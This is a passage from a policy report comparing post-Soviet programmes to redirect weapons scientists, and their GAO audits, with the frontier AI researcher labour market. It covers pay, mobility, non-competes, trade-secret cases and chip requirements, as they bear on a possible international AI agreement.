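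The department had up to ten stages of review to prevent this, but reviewers at each stage tended to rely on someone else to check people's backgrounds. The department's list for one project had 27 participants, but 152 people eventually got paid. On another project, an American laboratory official was sure he was supporting former bioweapons scientists until the Russian project leader told the auditors that his institute had never worked on bioweapons. The department cancelled the project that month.

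The Energy Department replied that payment records for all its projects showed that a majority of the people supported had weapons experience. GAO doubted that the department could have analysed the records properly in the time it took to comment on the draft. Both figures could be right, because the auditors had chosen their projects by judgement rather than at random, and the sample covered only 38 percent of the people IPP had supported. A majority overall would have had weapons experience if just over 52 percent of the others did.

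The department also had little trust in what participants said about their backgrounds. Some laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade asking participants about their past work, so some weapons scientists may not have disclosed theirs. But institutes that wanted grants had a reason to exaggerate their staff's experience. The true share of weapons scientists is therefore uncertain, though even a bare majority would have been well below what the rules required.

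The job figures were less reliable still. The department reported 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, based on what companies and institutes told it. Nearly a third were part-time, and some of the claims fell apart when auditors visited:

| Jobs reported | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| 350 from making radioisotopes | At most 160 at the institute that had reported them, mostly part-time |
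| 510 from developing thorium reactor fuel | Over 400 had depended on another Energy Department contract, and no more than 12 people were still involved |
| 250 at two institutes | At one of the two, production had not started and no scientist had a new job |

One company official calculated his jobs figure by dividing the company's spending at the institutes by an engineer's average salary. The department said it had since confirmed the 350 radioisotope jobs, including those at partner institutes, but it gave the auditors no evidence. It also argued that a part-time job counted as long as it tied a former weapons scientist to civilian work. That is fair if the aim is to make foreign offers less tempting, but not if it is to move people out of weapons institutes for good.

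### What the agencies wanted

Sharon Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, puts more of the blame for the poor results on the American agencies. Others had blamed small budgets, weak coordination in Washington or Russian obstruction. Weiner studied four programmes run by the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and argues that each department defined the task, carried it out and measured success in ways that suited its own needs. Congress made this worse by never settling whether the money was for defence or charity to a former enemy. Programme managers always feared new conditions or cuts, and chose their goals accordingly.

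Much in the audits supports her. The national laboratories proposed IPP projects and earned money by supervising them. A senior Energy Department official told the auditors that the department had extended IPP beyond its original purpose, to Iraq, Libya and an American nuclear energy initiative, to keep it relevant. By May 2007, 97 percent of the $934,000 spent on the Libya work had gone to the American laboratories. The department had a partial excuse, since the Libyan government was paying its former weapons scientists and they did not need American salaries.

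Weiner goes further and argues that the United States would have lagged in creating jobs even with full Russian cooperation and far more money. This is hard to test because the programmes had neither. The closed cities were remote, had little private business and required visitors to apply 45 days ahead, and Russia had refused 25 requests for access since 1999. The computer company in Sarov shows that an employer could succeed there without the agencies, but also that hiring 100 people might take seven years.

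She does credit the programmes with bringing Washington and Moscow into closer cooperation than American leaders would otherwise have chosen, and with giving some scientists most or all of their income when conditions were worst. Some institutes, she writes, would not have survived without the money.

### Paying the team to stay together

There is strong evidence that foreign money helped hold institutes together. In 2007, officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said IPP helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Critics could use this against the programmes, because an institute that survives can go on making weapons. Digges (2008) reported that Representative John Dingell asked whether IPP had "perversely funded" a new generation of weapons scientists.

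Many of the younger scientists who received grants might otherwise have gone to the United States or Western Europe. Keeping one of them in Russia instead prevented no dangerous transfer and left the institute with another trained person. The Energy Department replied that projects sometimes needed younger staff to succeed, and that this success helped attract the older weapons scientists. Officials at the Livermore laboratory said the programmes included younger scientists because older colleagues could pass weapons expertise on to them, which is also a reason to worry about paying an institute to recruit them.

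How far the grants preserved a team depends on what would have happened without them. At Arzamas-16, research funding had fallen to about a quarter of its 1980s level, yet the National Research Council found no corresponding reduction in the number of scientists and engineers. Most of the 5,000 people who had left the payroll worked in services that the institute had privatised. The government restricted movement, other jobs were scarce and the staff wanted to stay, so most of the team would probably have remained without the ISTC. Foreign money could matter much more at an institute that relied on it for half its budget. The State Department's reviewers considered whether each project might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research.

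The Energy Department denied that it was supporting a weapons complex, saying that only one of the institutes the auditors visited still did weapons work. The auditors replied that more than one institute had told them it still did such work, and that many others did research with possible weapons uses.

A better defence is that scientists at a stable institute are less likely to pass on their skills. They have salaries and colleagues to lose, and someone is likely to notice if a specialist disappears for a month. If the institute closes, its former employees may need money and nobody will be watching them. Danilenko, the explosives specialist, approached Iran only after leaving his laboratory. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes also said that salaries now arrived regularly and that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. The argument is plausible, although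 the officials were unlikely to say otherwise about their own staff, and much of the improvement was due to Russia's recovery.

Steadier salaries do not help if the institute itself deals with the foreign buyer. Arnaudo writes in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some IPP-funded facilities also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr, Iran. Some members of Congress therefore asked whether IPP was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. The plant was a civilian project that Moscow had approved, so paying scientists more reliably would not have stopped the institutes from working on it.

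Washington could accept intact nuclear teams because Russia was keeping its warheads anyway. The objection to keeping teams together is much stronger for biological weapons. Russia had promised to have none, the inspections meant to confirm this had stalled, and a bioweapons team that stayed together might have been part of a hidden programme. An AI agreement would resemble the biological case because its parties would also have promised to stop.

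### Counting scientists

In 2007 IPP's long-term targets were to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. It had based them on a 1991 estimate that the former Soviet Union had 60,000 experts at risk. In 2006 the department accepted that the number had fallen to about 35,000 but kept the old targets.

Even with an up-to-date estimate, a count of participants would not show how many transfers the grants prevented. The Congressional Budget Office (1999) noted how hard it is to predict how many Russian scientists a jobs programme would dissuade from helping other countries build nuclear weapons. A head count also treats every scientist alike, so a programme that pays 1,000 junior chemists whom nobody is trying to recruit would look about eleven times better than one that pays 90 of a country's 100 enrichment specialists.

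Judging programmes by head count also encourages the wrong choices. The easiest way to meet the target is to pay many people for a few days each at institutes that already know how to apply. Reaching a secretive institute with a dozen dangerous specialists takes years and adds little to the total.

A better measure would be the share of people from the skill groups and institutes of greatest concern who had a secure, legal income. In 2001, the State Department could not calculate even a rough version of this. It had funded about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, but estimates of the original total ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so it had reached between 13 and 32 percent. GAO wanted the Energy Department to assess the risk by country and institute, and by September 2007, thirteen years after IPP began, the department had started such an analysis of institutes.

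Programmes could also have checked what happened to participants after their funding ended. An evaluator could have asked a random sample, two and five years later, where they worked, whether they still had weapons duties and whether anyone had tried to recruit them. Some would have lied or refused to answer, and a host government might have forbidden the questions. Still, comparing participants with similar scientists who had received no funding, as Ball and Gerber attempted in their survey, would have given better evidence about prevention than another annual count of participants.

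### Deciding when to stop

Officials who measure a programme's success by the number of people it pays have no obvious reason to end it. Energy Department officials told the auditors in September 2007 that IPP did not yet need an exit strategy, though in its formal reply two months later the department acknowledged that it should think more about one for Russia. A senior Russian atomic energy official had already said that the programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the scientists posed no risk. One Ukrainian institute had a new marble foyer and a collection of fine art, though the department said that a former employee who had succeeded in the West had paid for the renovation.

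The State Department had a workable test for "graduating" institutes from American support at the science centres, which included whether an institute could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. It considered the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow, ready to graduate in 2003. The Energy Department then funded six new IPP projects there and at a related company. In 2007 it was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated.

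But people who once worked at a solvent institute may still be short of money. A test based on the institute's payroll would have missed Danilenko, as well as retired technicians on small pensions. By 2007 the Energy Department believed that a mass exodus was no longer a threat, and that the remaining danger was foreign governments recruiting particular people. If so, it made sense to stop paying whole institutes but continue some help for individuals with rare skills, wherever they now worked.

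Ending funding too early is also risky, because scientists' incomes can collapse again. After the rouble crashed in August 1998, Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) quoted an assessment that the danger of proliferation was "extremely high". A funder could end routine grants but keep a small reserve and an up-to-date list of the people who would need help first. The reserve would have to pay quickly, which IPP would have struggled to do. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes had waited between three months and a year for their money, and in September 2007 the programme had about $30 million unspent.

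In practice, political decisions determined when the programmes ended. NCI closed in September 2006 because the agreement between the two governments had expired and they did not renew it. The ISTC's work in Russia ended because the Russian government withdrew.

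## Observation of the labour market: what moves AI researchers and what holds them

By the time the redirection programmes closed, most of the scientists they had supported no longer needed them. Frontier AI researchers have never needed such support. Employers compete for them so hard that their pay, moves and lawsuits make the news. As long as their work is legal, this makes them far easier to observe than the staff of a closed city.

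### Pay

钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, puts the average stock pay of an OpenAI employee at about $1.5 million, and the usual pay of a senior Google DeepMind researcher at $500,000 to $2 million a year. The largest figures are doubtful. In July 2025, when Meta was assembling a superintelligence laboratory, reports described signing bonuses of $100 million. Rivals confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but its spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

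In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, recruiters and researchers describe the pay scale in China:

| Group | Yearly pay | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after researchers | over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | a few per company |
| Well-known specialists | over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
| The best new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($700,000) | dozens per company |
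| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) | the largest group |

Doctoral interns on the main projects can earn 5,000 yuan a day, about half what they made in a month two years earlier. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives a much lower maximum of 20 million yuan. Both accounts rely on recruiters, who have an interest in high pay.

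*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里。* (宁, 2026) argues that employers set the highest salaries by asking how much they would lose if a rival had the person. On this account, companies pay for denial, as governments did when they funded idled weapons scientists. If this is right, an agreement that stopped the race would remove part of this pay, because a company barred from training a better model loses less when a rival hires its staff. A government outside the agreement could then hire these researchers for less.

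### How often they move

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that Anthropic still had 80 percent of its recruits after two years. The figure was 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

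Counts of arrivals and departures make the market look even less stable. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures 宁 takes from the data firm People in AI. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but its research staff had also grown by about 150 percent. If that growth took a year, at least 60 percent of the researchers were new, and median tenure would have been under a year even if nobody had left.

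AI researchers often leave in groups. Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI within two weeks. Over about a year, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. An employer that wants a team's shared skill can therefore hire much of the team. Recruiters for weapons programmes rarely managed this without the military to move people.

Fame does not keep researchers at their companies either. Lacsina reports in *The AI talent war just escalated* that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI the same month. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng resigned from the start-up Thinking Machines on 27 July, saying she was exhausted. Two days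 later, she was reported to be leading OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself.

Researchers who leave also start companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines in 2025, and nine of OpenAI's eleven founders have left. Investors were so eager to fund Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, that he turned most of them away. An AI researcher may need only money and chips, whereas an unemployed Soviet designer needed a foreign state that already had a weapons programme. Monitoring under an agreement would therefore have to cover new laboratories as well as recruiters from existing ones.

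### National origin and flows between countries

The American AI research workforce depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied the top fifth of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025, even though relations between the two governments had worsened. But those who stayed had good jobs at the most advanced companies, and an agreement would take away part of what kept them.

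钟 reports that ethnic Chinese researchers are now returning from America faster, but gives no count. China relies less on returnees than it used to. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's papers had never left China for study or work.

Reluctance to live in the recruiting country helped keep Soviet biologists from spreading their skills, but it is a much weaker barrier for AI researchers. Few Russians wanted to live in Iran, whatever it paid. A Chinese researcher in California who moves to Shanghai may be going home to parents and old classmates, and the same is true of many researchers from India, France or Canada who return to their own countries. Governments could easily overreact to this. Most of these researchers have given no sign of wanting to leave, and suspicion helped drive Qian Xuesen out of the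 United States.

### Contracts and garden leave

During *garden leave*, a departing employee is paid but may not work for a competitor. British courts enforce garden leave and non-compete clauses that go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape, so the clauses evidently delayed people who wanted to leave.

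California law voids nearly all employee non-competes, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state, and since 2024 the law has also voided non-competes signed in other states.

The best evidence on non-compete clauses comes from Michigan, which began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared the state's inventors with those in other states that did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially if they specialized in narrow fields. But Marx, Singh and Fleming found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that the change also pushed inventors to states that did not enforce the clauses, and that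 this effect was strongest for those with the most influential work. A similar restraint on AI researchers might make most of them less likely to change jobs but push some of the best to a country outside the agreement.

Garden leave works partly by letting knowledge go stale. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, someone who returns after 12 months knows methods that need about three times as much computing power as the newest ones. Under a ban that halted research everywhere, a year's wait would achieve much less. Garden leave also depends on the employer wanting to enforce it, and a company barred from frontier work has less reason to pay lawyers to protect its lead.

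Some contracts restrict speech instead of work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff objected to a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, and that Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits. Such a clause doesn't keep skills from a rival, but it could discourage the employees best placed to report that their company was breaking an agreement.

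### Unvested equity

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. A researcher with $6 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $4.5 million by leaving after one year. That would stop most people from moving for a slightly better salary, but a rival can make up the loss by adding the same amount to its offer.

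The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that might be worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed this. Tulloch refused the offer, presumably keeping a large stake in his own company, but joined Meta that October. His shares and his commitment to the start-up had kept him there for a few months. Competition among employers is also weakening this restraint. In December 2025 OpenAI reportedly dropped the waiting period before new employees' shares begin to vest, to make joining less risky for recruits.

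Nobody has isolated how much unvested shares reduce departures, because the companies with valuable shares also tend to have the best computers and colleagues. The effect would depend on the share price. If an agreement halved the value of the company in the example, the researcher would give up $2.25 million by leaving instead of $4.5 million. Unvested shares would do least to keep researchers just after the ban began, when foreign recruiters would be busiest. Staff who have already sold their vested shares may also be rich enough to work anywhere, including on a project that pays badly but lets them continue their research.

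### Trade secret suits and prosecutions

American law forbids departing employees to take an employer's secrets but lets them use their general skill and experience. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI, a restriction that a non-compete agreement could not have imposed. In February 2026 the judge dismissed xAI's separate complaint against OpenAI because it described no wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

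The criminal case closest to weapons brain drain is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models, and uploaded them to a personal account. A young Chinese company was trying to recruit him at the time, and he later founded his own. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that he told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer, and that he applied to a talent programme run by the city of Shanghai.

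A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand, each carrying up to ten years in prison, and Ding is appealing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In October the State Department sanctioned his company, an investment firm and the firm's funds, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

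If the theft really was feeble, it is not reassuring that it went on for about a year and that police arrested Ding only in March 2024. Ding also left copies for prosecutors to find, but someone who carries the same ideas in their head leaves no such evidence and need not even change jobs to pass them on. 智能涌现 describes Chinese researchers who, in job interviews, tell a rival how their team trains its models, and it calls interviews the most frequent source of leaked technical detail. Prosecutions may deter people from copying files, but they can do little to stop them from sharing what they remember.

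### Export rules that apply to people

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country, so an employer in California may need a licence before showing a Chinese engineer a controlled design. The arms export law has a similar rule, and in 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under that law. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on a project for military drones.

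Roth's case probably made universities more careful, but the rule has large gaps for AI. It exempts permanent residents, published research and anything not on a government control list, so it does not cover most of what a frontier researcher knows about training models. The American chip controls of October 2022 also mostly exempted deemed exports, because restricting them would have forced chip companies to remove many of their own engineers. A wider rule would create the same problem in AI laboratories. It would also apply only when knowledge is disclosed, so it could not cover a researcher who learned the methods lawfully and then went home.

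Since 12 October 2022, the same chip controls have required *US persons* (citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States) to have a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, even if every machine and drawing involved is foreign. This is the closest existing law to a ban on helping another country with restricted AI research.

The restriction worked within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. American chip-equipment makers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC, which also asked its own American staff to leave. The Wall Street Journal had counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them had to choose between their job and their American citizenship. Later filings by the Chinese chip-equipment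 maker AMEC list its head, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese citizen.

Companies with business in America obeyed the rule promptly, but people whose careers were in China had a way to avoid it. The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge, because Washington restricted machines and parts at the same time. By August 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing chips for a new Huawei phone, though many in Washington had thought it could not make such chips in quantity.

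### China's travel limits

Beijing relies more on controlling who leaves the country. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) relays Bloomberg reports that China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. The reports rest on unnamed sources.

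The published law is narrower than the limits on AI staff, which reportedly apply even to people accused of nothing. Under rules in force since 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken its technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits crimes abroad that threaten national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) links the rules to officials' worry about losing technology, which had led Beijing in April to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. The authorities say ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

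A government that controls the border can keep a named engineer at home, as Russia did at a Moscow airport in 1992, but it is doubtful that this keeps more talent overall. Bloomberg's reporters suggest that ambitious people may now leave early in their careers, before anyone thinks they are worth holding. A travel ban also doesn't stop people from giving advice by video call, and it keeps together the Chinese teams that other parties to an AI agreement would worry about.

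### Liang Mong-song

The closest industrial case of technical capability moving with a person is Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who spent 17 years at TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. He left in February 2009 after losing out on a promotion. His contract barred him from working for competitors for two years. During that time he took a teaching post at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and he joined Samsung in July 2011.

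TSMC sued, and an expert report it commissioned found that Samsung's chips had grown more like TSMC's with each generation, according to the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang from revealing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, even though his non-compete had long expired. The order kept him from working for Samsung for only a few months and could not undo the four years of work he had already done. By then Samsung had started mass production of its 14-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a more advanced process), several months before TSMC's equivalent, and had won part of Apple's business.

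In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was then struggling to get beyond 28 nanometres. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. In a resignation letter of December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which he said would take most companies ten or more. He was in a dispute with the board at the time and had reason to stress his own importance, but he eventually stayed. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip on the market that looked like a close copy of TSMC's.

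Samsung and SMIC both had advantages besides Liang. Samsung was spending billions, had developed earlier processes jointly with IBM and had hired other people from TSMC. SMIC had state money, imported machines, training from the machines' suppliers, and many more Taiwanese engineers. A company also tends to hire someone like Liang when it has just decided to push hard, so some of the progress would have come without him. Still, two very different companies leapt forward soon after he arrived. Liang reportedly urged Samsung to skip a generation and go straight to 14 nanometres, the kind of judgement that documents rarely convey. He probably saved each company time, perhaps a year or more, but nobody has measured how much.

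His skill kept its value through a two-year wait. He was still worth hiring eight years after leaving TSMC, although he had spent much of that time at another leading company. But he could not make up for the equipment SMIC lacked. The company has never been able to buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and its progress beyond 7 nanometres has been slow and expensive.

There are similar stories about AI companies. Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on training models with images and video, moved to ByteDance in 2024, and 智能涌现 credits him with a rapid breakthrough there that led to its video generator Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the Chinese company Zhipu's models, moved to Moonshot and is listed as an author of its K3 model. He worked on the model's programming skills, which are Zhipu's speciality. The same doubts apply, since ByteDance also had enormous resources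 and had decided to spend them on video.

### A slowdown by choice

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give it time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step.

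For the staff, the delay mostly meant new assignments. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work for an indefinite period. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). These moves redirected staff within one company, without a grant or a change of employer, and nobody is known to have lost pay. The company's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so employees who held them gained on paper.

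Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that it would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Researchers could keep testing ideas and practising their skills while the largest training run was delayed. An agreement that capped only training runs would leave them in much the same position, ready to start again at once.

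Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage. Others replied that reassigning so many researchers was expensive, and that an employee would probably expose a sham. Both sides could be partly right.

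A company can evidently move a hundred or more specialists off frontier work without a mass departure in the first days. But these specialists had joined a company known for its concern with safety, expected pretraining to resume within weeks, and still had interesting problems to solve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, though 新智元 reports that he has also warned staff that more and more people are coming for the money. Amodei considers a full halt neither possible nor desirable. Employees who agree with him might accept a delay but refuse to give up the work for years.

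### How they differ from the Soviet scientists

An ordinary researcher at a Chinese AI company now earns at least $23,000 a month, more than 200 times the $100 or so that senior Soviet germ-weapons specialists earned in the late 1990s. Grants the size of the ISTC's would make little difference to AI researchers at that pay.

AI researchers also have better outside options than the weapons designers in Sarov, who had spent their careers on a product only their government could lawfully buy. AI researchers can go into finance, medicine or ordinary software, so an agreement that idled them would leave few of them desperate. They could also turn down any civilian job a government offered.

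Soviet secrecy hid weapons designers from foreign recruiters. AI companies guard their methods, but they name their researchers on papers and announce new hires, so a recruiter could draw up a list in an afternoon. This openness also makes it harder to hire someone secretly. Colleagues and journalists would soon notice if a well-known researcher stopped posting, publishing and answering messages, though they might not notice if a capable but little-known 26-year-old engineer did the same.

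Loyalty to a state also mattered more in the Soviet case. Many weapons scientists believed they were defending their country and kept working for it even when it stopped paying them. Most frontier AI researchers work for private companies, often outside the country where they grew up, and change employers without feeling that they have betrayed anyone. Many of them are attached to the work itself. A physicist on an ISTC grant could keep doing physics, whereas an AI researcher under a ban might keep the salary but lose the research, and a country outside the agreement could offer the chance to resume it.

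## Measurements: how much frontier AI capability depends on its researchers

The enormous sums that AI companies pay a few researchers are a poor measure of what another country would gain by hiring one of them, because the companies are also paying to keep them from rivals. Better measures are what these researchers know that nobody has published, how many chips they need to use that knowledge, and how much of their work AI systems can already do.

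### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate counts jobs, so it includes engineers whom a company could replace in weeks and omits university researchers who could learn frontier work quickly. It dates from 2025 and is probably too low now, since Anthropic's research staff, for example, has grown by about 150 percent.

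Perhaps only a few hundred frontier AI researchers are critical. The evidence for this is thin, but pay offers a rough check. Recruiters in China say a few researchers at each large company earn over 100 million yuan a year, and another 10 to 20 earn over 10 million. If a dozen companies worldwide each had 13 to 25 such people, the total would be about 150 to 300. This estimate counts the people employers compete for, who may not be the ones progress depends on.

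David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI Lab, has given a still lower figure, "sub-150". This is one executive's impression and depends on a very high standard for who counts. Luan's career fits the idea that a few people hold most of the value. According to GeekWire, Amazon hired Luan and other leaders of the start-up Adept and licensed its technology, while the remaining employees carried on without them. Being recruited this way also gives Luan some reason to believe that such talent is rare.

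If the low figures were right, a policy aimed at researchers would need to cover very few people. But companies have lost many celebrated researchers without falling behind. Most of OpenAI's founders have left, and it still makes some of the strongest models. More than half of the team that built DeepSeek's competitive models had never studied or worked outside China. A group of 150 may be enough to build a frontier model, but other people may be able to build one too.

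### What they know that others do not

Companies rarely say which of their knowledge is most valuable, but an investigation of Anthropic gave some indication. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It was also about to sell shares to the public and may have had other reasons for discretion.

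*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the public list of the kinds of data METR saw. The list includes measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error), the computing power used for each, and test scores for unreleased models. An employee who remembered even roughly how these numbers were related could tell a new employer how to allocate its chips.

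Knowing what failed may be just as valuable. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, then both at Google, said in 2025 that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones. A company may need a costly training run to learn that an idea fails at scale, but a departing researcher can pass on the result in a sentence. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. Other skills are harder to transfer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the research that goes into a frontier model from the engineering, which includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Much of that engineering probably depends on tacit knowledge held by teams.

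Secrets can last a surprisingly long time even between nearby companies. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If the same method caused both speedups, it took about a year to have its full effect at Anthropic, which was hiring OpenAI's engineers the whole time. But Anthropic may have known the method earlier and lacked the chips, or the will, to use it on a large scale.

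The lead over the public is shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both comparisons understate insiders' lead, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. People who download a model can also learn only part of how its makers trained it.

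### How many chips an idea needs

A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement, found that about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight high-end chips. Barnett counted in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and the limit was equivalent to around 10²¹ arithmetic operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform that many operations in about four days, and they cost roughly $250,000 in 2025.

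The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities and would require no approval for training runs below 10²² operations. Half of the methods Barnett studied could therefore have been developed on machines that the chip rules would not cover. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips. However, the sample includes only methods that worked, in two models whose makers published a good deal about them. Companies that publish less may depend more on methods that can be found only through large experiments.

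According to Scher's summary, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scales. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each input. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

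The scale of a secret project affects a recruit's value in two opposite ways. A project with few chips could not run the large experiments itself, so it would gain a lot from someone who had already seen the results. But it might also be too small to benefit from what that person knew. In Davidson's example, a recruit who brought the design to a project limited to 10²⁰ operations would improve its efficiency by only a tenth. Recruits are therefore most dangerous when they work for a government that already has many chips, much as Iraq was best placed to use foreign specialists because it had nearly everything else.

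### Better methods and more chips

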